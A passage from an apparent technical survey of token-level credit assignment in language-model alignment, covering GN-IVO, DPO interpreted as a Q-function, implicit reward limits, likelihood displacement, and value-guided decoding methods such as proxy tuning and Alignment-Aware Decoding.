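The model's own probabilities therefore give the value of any partial response, up to the unknown constant log Z(x). ShiQ absorbs this constant into the shift of its logits. Other methods train an extra network to estimate it, which uses more memory and adds a source of error.

GN-IVO samples a group of K answers to the same prompt, so that Z(x) is the same for all of them. For each answer i, it cuts the text at a random position t and computes the ratio ρ_i = π(y_<t|x)/π_old(y_<t|x), where π_old is a frozen copy of the policy from the previous round. The loss is

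−Σ_i w_i log( ρ_i / Σ_j ρ_j ), with w_i = exp(R_i/β) / Σ_j exp(R_j/β).

Z(x) multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so it cancels. Beginnings that lead to high-scoring answers gain probability relative to the others in the group.

Choi and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the soft value up to a constant, given unlimited data and model capacity. The proof covers only texts that π_old can produce and uses the raw weights exp(R_i/β). For stability, their implementation divides the weights by the group total, as in the formula above, which changes the target. In the lecture example with groups of two and β = 0.2, the loss at the opening word is lowest when "Very" has a probability of 0.65, whereas the exact solution gives 0.84. Larger groups reduce the gap, and GN-IVO scored higher as K grew.

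The method trains on the beginnings of sampled answers, so the values of unsampled tokens depend on the softmax and generalization. It does not bootstrap, so errors in later values do not spread to earlier tokens. The policy also writes new answers in every round, so the reward model scores answers that contain overrated tokens. Errors can still come from faults in the reward model and from noise, since a weak opening can get credit for an ending that happens to be good.

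The table gives the average reward for the two text tasks with the greatest differences. "Whole answer" is a version of GN-IVO that treats the complete text as a single step.

| Model and task | GRPO | GN-IVO, whole answer | GN-IVO, token level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, assistant | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 1.15 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Llama 3B, assistant | 2.01 | 2.56 | 3.37 |
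| Llama 3B, summaries | 2.34 | 3.40 | 3.35 |

Token-level credit helped in three of the four cases and made little difference in the other. But the scores come from the kind of learned reward model that the policies were trained to score well on, so the gains could partly come from exploiting the reward model. Choi and colleagues also report the best of three training runs on the test set. Maths answers are harder to exploit because a program checks them. On maths problems, GN-IVO treats each reasoning step, not each token, as an action. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it solved 30.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 30.

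Choi and colleagues also compared two methods that train an explicit value network, DRO for whole answers and OREO for individual tokens. OREO scored lower than DRO on all three text tasks with both models. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning accurate values at every token, but they did not measure the accuracy of OREO's values or of those implicit in GN-IVO.

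## Direct preference optimization read as learning a Q-function

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its original derivation assigns no value to single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same training loss also follows from rewards for individual tokens. On that reading, a DPO model's probabilities contain an advantage for every token, so anyone who has trained one gets token-level values without extra training. How far to trust those values depends on how much we can infer about single tokens from preferences between whole answers.

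### The preference model and the DPO loss

DPO rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward R(x,y), and that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp R(x,y_w) / ( exp R(x,y_w) + exp R(x,y_l) ) = σ( R(x,y_w) − R(x,y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the two rewards matters. In the lecture example, "Very clear." has a reward of 1.0 and "Not bad." a reward of 0.8, so people prefer the former 55% of the time. Against "Very dull.", with a reward of 0, they prefer it 73% of the time.

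DPO merges the two usual steps of fitting a reward model to people's choices and training a policy to earn that reward. The exact solution of the KL-penalized problem for whole answers is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the partition function. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. Put the model in training, π, in place of π*, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that people actually made. The result is the DPO loss for one pair:

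−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

When training starts, π equals π_ref, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the log-ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. Training uses only the probabilities of recorded answers under the two models and doesn't sample new text.

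### The same loss from token rewards

Now suppose that every token a, added to text s, earns a reward r(s,a), and that people compare answers by the sum of their token rewards. A single reward at the end of the text is a special case. The optimal values then obey Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), which one can invert to r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). The optimal policy is π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), so Q(s,a) equals V(s) plus β times the token's log-ratio. Combining the two gives

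β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right side is Q(s,a) − V(s). Each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, is therefore its advantage in the KL-penalized problem.

Next, add this equation up over all the tokens of an answer. As in the derivation of ShiQ, the intermediate values cancel, and only the value of the prompt s₀ remains:

Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s₀) + Σ_t β log( π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ).

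Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so V(s₀), which equals β log Z(x), cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole answer, so the result is the original DPO loss.

The token-level derivation leaves the loss, and therefore the trained model, unchanged, but it lets us interpret the model's logits as a Q-function. Under the convention of Rafailov and colleagues, which includes β log π_ref(a|s) in the Q-value, the Q-function is the trained logits multiplied by β.

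Only two words matter in the lecture example, because the full stop always has a log-ratio of zero. The table gives β log(π*/π_ref) for each word at β = 0.2.

| Answer | Reward | Opening word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear. | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Not bad. | 0.8 | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Very dull. | 0.0 | 0.10 | −0.86 | −0.76 |
| Not good. | 0.0 | −0.23 | −0.53 | −0.76 |

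As in the ShiQ example, each sum is the answer's reward minus the prompt's soft value of 0.76, so the sums of any two answers differ by the same amount as their rewards. In "Not bad.", "Not" has a negative advantage because "Very" is the better first word, but the positive advantage of "bad" outweighs it. Measured against the reference policy, the same two words had advantages of −0.15 and 0.6. The advantage of "bad" is smaller here because the soft value after "Not" already reflects that the improved policy will usually choose it.

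### Any language model is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in text generation. The backward calculation turns rewards into Q-values, and subtracting V(s′) from each Q-value recovers the reward. Two different reward functions cannot share a Q-function. At the place closest to the end of a text where the two rewards differ, all later rewards are equal, so V(s′) is the same for both and the Q-values must differ. The argument works because a growing text never returns to an earlier state.

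It follows that the logits of any language model are the optimal Q-values for some reward, even if nobody has trained the model on preferences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, give a related identity. Define a model's implied reward for a complete answer as R_π(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), leaving out the prompt. For any beginning b of an answer,

β log( π(b) / π_ref(b) ) = β log E_ref[ exp( R_π(y)/β ) | b ],

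where the average runs over the ways that π_ref would complete b. The log-ratio of a partial answer is thus exactly the soft value of continuing it, but for the reward that the model itself implies. The identity holds for any two language models that give every text some probability, good or bad.

A result for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning reaches the same equation without reinforcement learning. An energy-based model scores complete answers and gives each a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The exact KL-penalized policy has this form, with the score R/β + log π_ref. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, start from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a sequence into next-token probabilities. They prove a one-to-one link between token scores r, which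 add up to the answer's score, and next-token logits q that produce the same distribution:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ_a′ exp q(s′,a′),

with the last term left out at the end of the text. This is the soft Bellman equation with β = 1, and r here includes log π_ref. Recovering the scores from the logits takes work that grows linearly with the length of the text. Going the other way takes work that grows exponentially, because every possible continuation counts.

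Blondel and colleagues also bound the error caused by imperfect logits. If no logit is off by more than ε, the KL divergence between the resulting model and the energy-based one is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. This guarantee is weak for long texts. With β = 0.1, a Q-value that is off by 0.1 shifts a logit by 1, and for 100 tokens the bound allows a divergence of 200 nats. In experiments with tiny synthetic language models, small enough to compute the sums exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum loss. But the proof of equivalence assumes a network that can represent any function. Blondel and colleagues point out that the logits, computed from the text so far, must reflect both the immediate score and the value of all possible futures. Their results cover learning from recorded answers and from a known reward, so they do not establish that DPO learns the right Q-function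 from preferences.

### What preferences between answers leave open

If people compared every pair of answers in the lecture example often enough, their choices would determine the token advantages. The comparisons would fix the differences between the sums, and the requirement that probabilities add up to one would fix the rest. Real datasets record far fewer comparisons. If people compare only "Very clear." with "Not good." and prefer the former 73% of the time, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the first answer's sum exceeds the second's by 1, which is true of very different policies.

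| Policy | "Very" as opening | "clear" after "Very" | "bad" after "Not" | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the opening | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Changes only the second word | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Exact optimum | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

All three policies have the same loss. The one that changes only the opening doubles the probability of "Very dull." from 25% to 50%, although nobody rated that answer and its reward is zero. This happens because the policy gives the opening credit that belongs to "clear". Which of these policies training produces depends on how the network generalizes, not on the preferences.

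Two other features of real data weaken the link between preferences and log-ratios. When both answers in a pair begin with the same words, the log-ratios of those words cancel in the loss, so the pair gives no direct information about them. If a dataset records only one choice per pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios grows, so the size of the log-ratios depends partly on when training stops.

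Preferences also cannot identify the token rewards themselves, even with unlimited data. Take any function Φ of the text so far that is zero at the end of a text, and define new rewards

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is potential-based shaping. The added terms cancel along an answer, as the values did, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues showed that it also leaves Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged. In the example, a reward of 1.0 on the full stop of "Very clear." is equivalent to rewards of 0.10 and 0.14 on its two words, as long as the other answers' rewards change in the same way. Any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model is therefore equivalent to some set of log-ratios, so DPO loses no generality by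 learning only those.

Shaping does not affect which next token is best, because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged. But it means that the reward of an individual token is not uniquely determined, and log-ratios are one of many conventions for dividing the credit among tokens. Missing coverage is the more serious problem because it makes the advantages arbitrary.

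In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case in which answers are one token long and the model's internal representations are fixed, so training changes only the output weights. They proved that the log-ratios then rank pairs of unseen tokens correctly exactly half the time, which is chance, however long training runs. The normalizing constant cancels between the two answers, so the loss contains only the logits of tokens in the training pairs, and training doesn't change the other logits. An ordinary reward model, which computes a score from the representation of the finished answer, can generalize to unseen tokens if similar answers have similar representations.

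In experiments with fully trainable networks, Razin and colleagues trained four small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer four sentences expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Ordinary reward models and log-ratios both ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still always right, but the log-ratios were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training must have lowered the log-ratios of the agreeing paraphrases relative to those of the disagreeing ones. Razin and colleagues attribute this to competition between tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of its likely alternatives in that context, which often have a similar meaning.

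The weakness is specific to changes of wording. When the subject changed, such as from general chat to maths or code, log-ratios did at least as well as ordinary reward models. These tests scored whole answers, but an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its token log-ratios, so an error in the sum means some of the token values are wrong.

### Tests of credit assignment

Rafailov and colleagues offered three examples as evidence that DPO can trace a preference back to particular words. They trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then inserted errors into correct summaries and coloured each token by its log-ratio. One post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, which the altered summary changed to a $250,000 offer and a management position. The log-ratios changed at both errors but hardly at all on the other words. The model also flagged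 "busted knee" in a summary about a runner with shin splints, and "iPhone" in one about choosing a camera.

The second error in the salary example interested Rafailov and colleagues most, because the model flagged it even though the text before it already contained a mistake. They considered this a possible sign of stitching. But these are selected pictures with planted errors, so they do not show how often the method finds an error or flags a correct word. The researchers themselves called the evidence qualitative and asked for larger studies.

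Yuan and colleagues tested whether DPO yields useful scores for reasoning steps, which are longer than tokens. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, drawn from eight sampled solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems. They then used it to score other models' solutions to test problems, taking the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4, 16 or 64 solutions gave an average accuracy of 50.4%. Their version of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels each step by sampling many continuations from it, reached 47.8%, and the log-probabilities of the Llama model before DPO reached 45.8%. So DPO on whole solutions produced useful scores for steps. But leaving out the reference model during scoring made little difference, which suggests that the ranking did not depend on the exact form of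 the advantage.

When the same trained model solved problems itself, its accuracy on a set of 500 fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. KTO, a related objective that learns from single answers labelled good or bad, raised the model's own accuracy to 46.6% but gave the weakest step scores of the objectives tested. In the exact theory, the advantages and the optimal policy are two forms of the same object, so good values would come with a good policy.

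Razin and colleagues explain how a model can rank answers well without being able to generate good ones. They proved that a model's log-ratios can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the probability of a correct answer rises by no more than a constant factor, so a probability close to zero under the reference model stays close to zero. They demonstrated this on a puzzle that asks for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The log-ratios distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on test puzzles, but the model never produced a valid route. Their result does not explain the loss of skill that Yuan and colleagues observed.

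*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found less encouraging results for single tokens. In a worked maths problem, the DPO log-ratios gave high rewards to line breaks but not to the figures that decided whether the solution was correct. The paper then used the log-ratios of a 70-billion-parameter model as token rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of maths problems, and compared them with a whole-answer reward and with Q-RM, the paper's own method. Q-RM is a separate network that scores each token. It learns from the same pairs of answers by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to the average of its token scores. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt.

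| Reward used in training | PPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| One reward for the whole answer | 46.7 | 48.6 |
| DPO log-ratio for each token | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Q-RM score for each token | 52.6 | 53.3 |

The log-ratios produced better results than the whole-answer reward under PPO and worse results under the other training algorithm. The discount factor of 0.9 may partly explain the win under PPO, because it shrinks a reward at the end of the text to 0.5% of its size fifty tokens earlier. Discounting has much less effect on rewards given at every token. Q-RM had no extra information about which tokens mattered, so the preference pairs could support better token rewards than the log-ratios supplied. Chen and colleagues also found that the log-ratios ranked whole answers more accurately than Q-RM did but led to worse policies, so high accuracy on whole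 answers is poor evidence that a method assigns credit to the right tokens.

The division of credit also changes during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) found that the tokens with the largest log-ratios, positive or negative, overlapped by only 56% between early and late training. The variance of the log-ratio tended to be higher where the reference model was more uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86), so a large log-ratio there may be noise.

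Zhao and colleagues used both findings to reweight the tokens in the DPO loss, with a small network that updates the weights during training. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 40.8% to 50.6%. When the weights were computed only once, early in training, the win rate was 41.2%, which suggests that the later log-ratios are more informative. On the MT-Bench benchmark, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Language models judged the answers in these tests, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare the highly weighted tokens with errors that people had marked.

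### Why the likelihood of preferred answers falls

DPO usually makes even the preferred answers less likely, though it lowers the probability of the rejected ones more. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the preferred answer drops by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13.

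Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an identity. Averaged over text drawn from the reference policy,

E_ref[ β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ] = −β KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

The KL divergence is zero when training starts and positive as soon as the two models differ, so the average log-ratio has to fall. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO, which makes the reference policy approximate the distribution of those answers. Their likelihood then has to fall on average during DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the log-ratios of the preferred answers stayed above zero. The identity holds for any change to the model, good or bad, so a falling likelihood alone is not enough to tell whether training is going well.

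An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds the soft value of the prompt. In the lecture example, that value is 0.93 at β = 0.05, so "Not bad.", with a reward of 0.8, drops from 12.5% to 0.9%, even though people prefer it to both answers with a reward of zero. This decline is harmless because nearly all the probability goes to "Very clear.", which is a better answer.

But nothing guarantees that the probability goes to better answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated responses, which could lead to overfitting. Nobody has compared these responses with anything, so their high values come from the network's generalization alone. DPO therefore has extrapolation error even though it uses no bootstrapping and no explicit value network.

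*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the decline in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. The displacement is benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse or even opposite in meaning. Catastrophic cases occurred even when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. In a fully trainable network, all tokens depend on the same internal representation, so a change that widens the gap between two tokens can raise a third more than either.

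*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihood of both preferred and rejected answers fell sharply on test data, and identified the similarity of the paired answers as an important cause. When two answers share most of their content, lowering the likelihood of one tends to lower the likelihood of the other. Current methods of building datasets make such similarity likely. Zhao and colleagues, for example, had each model write five answers to a prompt and paired the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked.

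## Decoding with the values implicit in a DPO model

After DPO training, a decoder can compute the log-ratio of each token's probabilities under the new model and its reference model. In the exact theory, this log-ratio is the token's advantage divided by β, so the decoder can use it as a value estimate without further training. A decoder that only searches for answers that are likely under the DPO model doesn't need the reference model.

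### Beam search over a DPO model

Beam search keeps k partial texts, called beams. At every step it extends each beam with every possible next token, adds the token's log-probability to the beam's score, and keeps the k highest-scoring extensions. With k = 1 it is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. With a larger k, it can find an answer with an unlikely opening if the rest is likely enough.

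Rafailov and colleagues showed that, for an exact DPO policy, this score already contains the value of the unfinished text. Adding β log π_ref(a|s) to both sides of the advantage equation and summing over the first K tokens gives

Σ_{t<K} β log π*(a_t|s_t) = Σ_{t<K} [ r(s_t,a_t) + β log π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V(s_K) − V(s₀).

V(s₀) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the most likely partial text under the DPO model is the one with the highest sum of reward so far, β times its log-probability under the reference model, and value of continuing. In the lecture example at β = 0.2, the DPO model gives the opening "Very" a probability of 0.84, and 0.2 × log 0.84 = −0.035. The same number comes from adding the reward and value of continuing (0.863) to the reference term (−0.139) and subtracting V(s₀) (0.759).

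For finished answers, the search maximizes R(y) + β log π_ref(y). This is the KL-penalized reward without its entropy term. The entropy term favours policies that spread their probability over many answers. The reference term can outweigh the reward. In the lecture example, "Very clear." is the most likely answer when β is below about 2.5. Above that, the most likely answer is "Not good.", which has a reward of zero but a reference probability of 0.375, compared with 0.25 for "Very clear."

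### Why wider beams made answers worse

Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO, at three values of β, to summarize Reddit posts. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the ones people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points over a single beam, a gain comparable to published results for search with a trained value model. Beyond five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers. The researchers interpret the growing length as a sign of over-optimization, in which the search finds text whose learned reward is too high.

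But wide beams also harm models that have had no preference training. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that very wide beams lowered translation quality, mainly by making translations shorter. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) explains that a wider search finds the end-of-text token earlier, and that short candidates have an advantage because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), the most likely translation was empty for 51.8% of sentences, and narrow beams worked because they usually failed to find it. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that Cohen and Beck saw wide beams lower quality in summarization too, which was also the task in the DPO test.

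A drop in quality beyond five beams is therefore weak evidence of over-optimization. The change in length is better evidence, because ordinary models produce shorter text under wide beams and the DPO models produced longer text. Since each token can only lower the total log-probability, a long answer can score highest only if its tokens are nearly certain and stopping early is unlikely. For example, stopping now with a probability of 0.05 lowers the total by 3.0 nats, while writing 100 more tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and then stopping with a probability of 0.5 lowers it by 1.7. Preference training could create this pattern by making the model less likely to stop early. If the decoder also divides the score by length, a common correction for short translations, long predictable text gains a further advantage. Running the same beam widths on the reference model would show how much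 of the effect came from DPO, but the published comparison covers only the DPO models.

Later tests found smaller gains. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tried beam search on four Llama chat models. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose or fell by at most one point, and two reward models gave the beam-search answers lower scores for all four models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rewards implicit in these models do not match the judge's preferences. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on three datasets, and also found little or no benefit from adding beams.

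### Steering a large model with a small pair

The log-ratio can also steer a different model from the one that DPO trained. The decoder runs a large model π_base, a small tuned model π_tuned and the small model before tuning, π_ref, and samples each token from

π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) × ( π_tuned(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )^m.

The multiplier m is normally 1. Rafailov and colleagues point out that this is value-guided decoding with a guidance strength of m/β, because the log of the ratio is A(s,a)/β.

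*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls the method emulated fine-tuning. Its example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong one. The small untuned model gives high probability to the year of birth as well as to places. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the untuned model's leaves a preference for places over years, and the large model's own probabilities then favour the correct city.

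The procedure is only an approximation, even if the small pair is perfect. Reweighting complete answers exactly would require the partition function, so Mitchell and colleagues normalize the probabilities one token at a time. The small pair's advantages are also calculated as if the small tuned model will write the rest of the answer, but the steered large model writes it.

Across three model families and two sets of 256 prompts, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. Helpfulness improved less. GPT-4 did the scoring, but it agreed with human fact-checkers on only 61% of 100 checked answers. When the researchers examined 30 disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

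*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) developed the same formula under the name proxy tuning, adding the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the method closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its chat version, averaged over five measures, but results varied widely. It removed toxic answers completely and surpassed the chat version on open-ended questions that invite false answers. On arithmetic word problems, it raised accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, while the chat version reached 51.8%. When the small tuned model was trained on computer code, the steered large model usually did no better than that small model alone.

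A ratio can make even a very unlikely token the most likely one. Liu and colleagues steered large models with a small one trained on arithmetic solutions that mark the final answer with four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the steered answers used this format, which only the small model had learned. The researchers wanted this change, but an error in the ratio can raise a token just as far. Increasing m from 0.2 to 2 made answers steadily more truthful, while the share of informative answers peaked at m = 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger steering makes the model decline to answer too often.

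Mitchell and colleagues worried that the ratio of the large untuned model's token probability to the small untuned model's can become enormous for rare tokens. They tried a filter that ignores this ratio for tokens outside the small tuned model's set of most likely tokens. With the mildest setting, factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but with two stricter settings they rose to about 0.35. Helpfulness hardly changed. The decoder sampled tokens, so rare tokens had less influence than they would have if it had always picked the token with the largest ratio.

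### Searching in chunks with a weak guide

Zhou and colleagues score the large model's partial answers by their total log-ratio under the small pair. As in GN-IVO, this equals the soft value of continuing the answer, apart from a factor of 1/β and a constant for the prompt, so it estimates how well an unfinished answer will end. Chunk-level beam search keeps W partial answers. The large model samples K continuations of L tokens from each one, and the search keeps the W highest-scoring of the W × K results. This is best-of-N sampling with the log-ratio as the reward model when W = 1 and chunks are as long as the whole answer, and ordinary beam search when chunks are one token long and every possible token is a continuation.

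The sampling step limits exploitation because the large model has to generate a text before the small pair can score it. A token with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among 16 samples, however high its log-ratio. For most models, Zhou and colleagues also restricted sampling to the 50 most likely tokens.

Beirami and colleagues' bound for best-of-N sampling quantifies this limit when the search keeps a single text. Choosing one of 16 continuations adds at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the large model. A 100-token answer can then diverge by up to 37 nats with 5-token chunks, 7 nats with 30-token chunks, and 1.8 nats if the search chooses only among complete answers. Shorter chunks allow more steering but also more exploitation of errors in the values. In the experiments, short chunks worked best for making film reviews positive, and intermediate lengths worked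 best for summaries.

The AlpacaEval 2 test used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, and its reference model as the guide. Zephyr's own win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 13.2%. The table gives win rates in percent, adjusted for answer length. N, which equals W × K, was 16 for the two smaller Llama models and 4 for the others.

| Steered model | No guidance | Best-of-N with log-ratio | Chunk-level search |
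|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 |

A weak model can improve a much stronger one because the ratio of the probabilities from its tuned and untuned versions removes faults that the two share. But best-of-N sampling alone achieved between about half and nearly 90% of each gain, so values for partial answers contributed less than the log-ratio of the complete answer. Emulated fine-tuning with the same two versions slightly lowered the win rates of both Llama 2 models. It could not steer the other three models because it needs the full next-token probabilities of a model with the same vocabulary, while chunk-level search needs only samples.

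### Alignment-Aware Decoding

Berdoz and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, remove the large model and use the DPO model and its own reference model. They start from the flaw in likelihood search: a high reference probability can make a worse answer more likely than a better one. Their decoder, Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD), chooses the token with the largest log-ratio

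log( π_DPO(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

In the exact theory, this is the token with the highest soft value. In the lecture example, the decoder writes "Very clear." at any β, even when "Not good." is the most likely answer. The decoder can still miss the best answer, because a soft value also includes the bad continuations that the reference model would write. In the film review example of Snell and colleagues, it would choose the safe opening unless β was below about 0.3.

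With a real model, choosing the token with the largest log-ratio in the whole vocabulary usually produces degenerate text. No probability can exceed one, so a token with reference probability p can have a log-ratio of at most −log p. This limit is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99, and 20.7 for a token with a probability of one in a billion. A word that grammar requires therefore scores close to zero even when it is the only sensible choice, while a nonsense token can get a huge score from a tiny absolute change in its probability.

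The probabilities in this invented example show both failures. The first four rows are possible continuations of "Chihuahuas weigh", and the last two are continuations of "the United" in a text about American politics.

| Next token | π_ref | π_DPO | Log-ratio | Passes the filter at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | yes |
| between | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | yes |
| up | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 | yes |
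| gib | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | no |
| States | 0.990 | 0.985 | −0.005 | yes |
| state | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | no |

Without a filter, the decoder would write "Chihuahuas weigh gib" and "the United state". AAD therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least α times that of the most likely token. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.04 after "weigh" and 0.0985 after "United". The decoder picks "between" after "weigh", where greedy decoding would pick "about", and "States" after "United". When the top token's probability is above 1/(1 + α), or 0.91 here, no other token can pass. Setting α to 1 gives greedy decoding, and setting it to 0 leaves the ratio unfiltered.

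The filter comes from *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), which chose tokens by the ratio of their probabilities under a large and a small language model. In one of its examples, the nonsense token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, giving it a log-ratio of 10.6, higher than that of any sensible word. After "unic", the ending "orn" had a probability of almost 0.99 under both models and a log-ratio of only 0.0006.

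The filter removes rare tokens but doesn't correct the values of the rest. If DPO has wrongly raised the probability of a fairly common token, the same error helps that token pass the threshold and makes it more likely to have the largest log-ratio. The decoder's choice also depends on the largest log-ratios, which Zhao and colleagues found to be unstable during training.

### Rewards, beams and human ratings

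Berdoz and colleagues trained four models with DPO on a tenth of the training data from each of six preference datasets. They scored the answers with reward models trained on much more data. The table below gives the average rewards for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The version of emulated fine-tuning shown uses the same two models as AAD, with a strength setting of 4.

| Dataset | Greedy DPO | Best of 2 | Emulated fine-tuning | AAD |
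|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| Argilla | 2.55 | 3.16 | 4.65 | 5.90 |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 4.93 | 5.60 | 6.84 | 7.60 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 |
| Skywork | 13.64 | 14.15 | 15.57 | 19.27 |
| Nectar | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 |

AAD also scored highest with the other three models. It runs two models per token, which roughly halves the speed on a single GPU. On Skywork, best-of-4 sampling matched AAD's reward with about twice the computation, even though it selected responses with the same reward model used for the final scoring. On Argilla and Nectar, even 50 samples did not match AAD's reward. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the matching reference model with smaller general-purpose Llama models, AAD's reward on Argilla fell from 5.90 to 2.79 or less.

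These models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all the weights of two smaller models, the margins shrank and emulated fine-tuning beat AAD in three of twelve comparisons. They explain that full training puts more of the preference signal into the DPO model, leaving less for the decoder to add. AAD still did well on OLMo 2, a pair of open models with full DPO training. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it beat greedy decoding in 71.5% of comparisons at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion.

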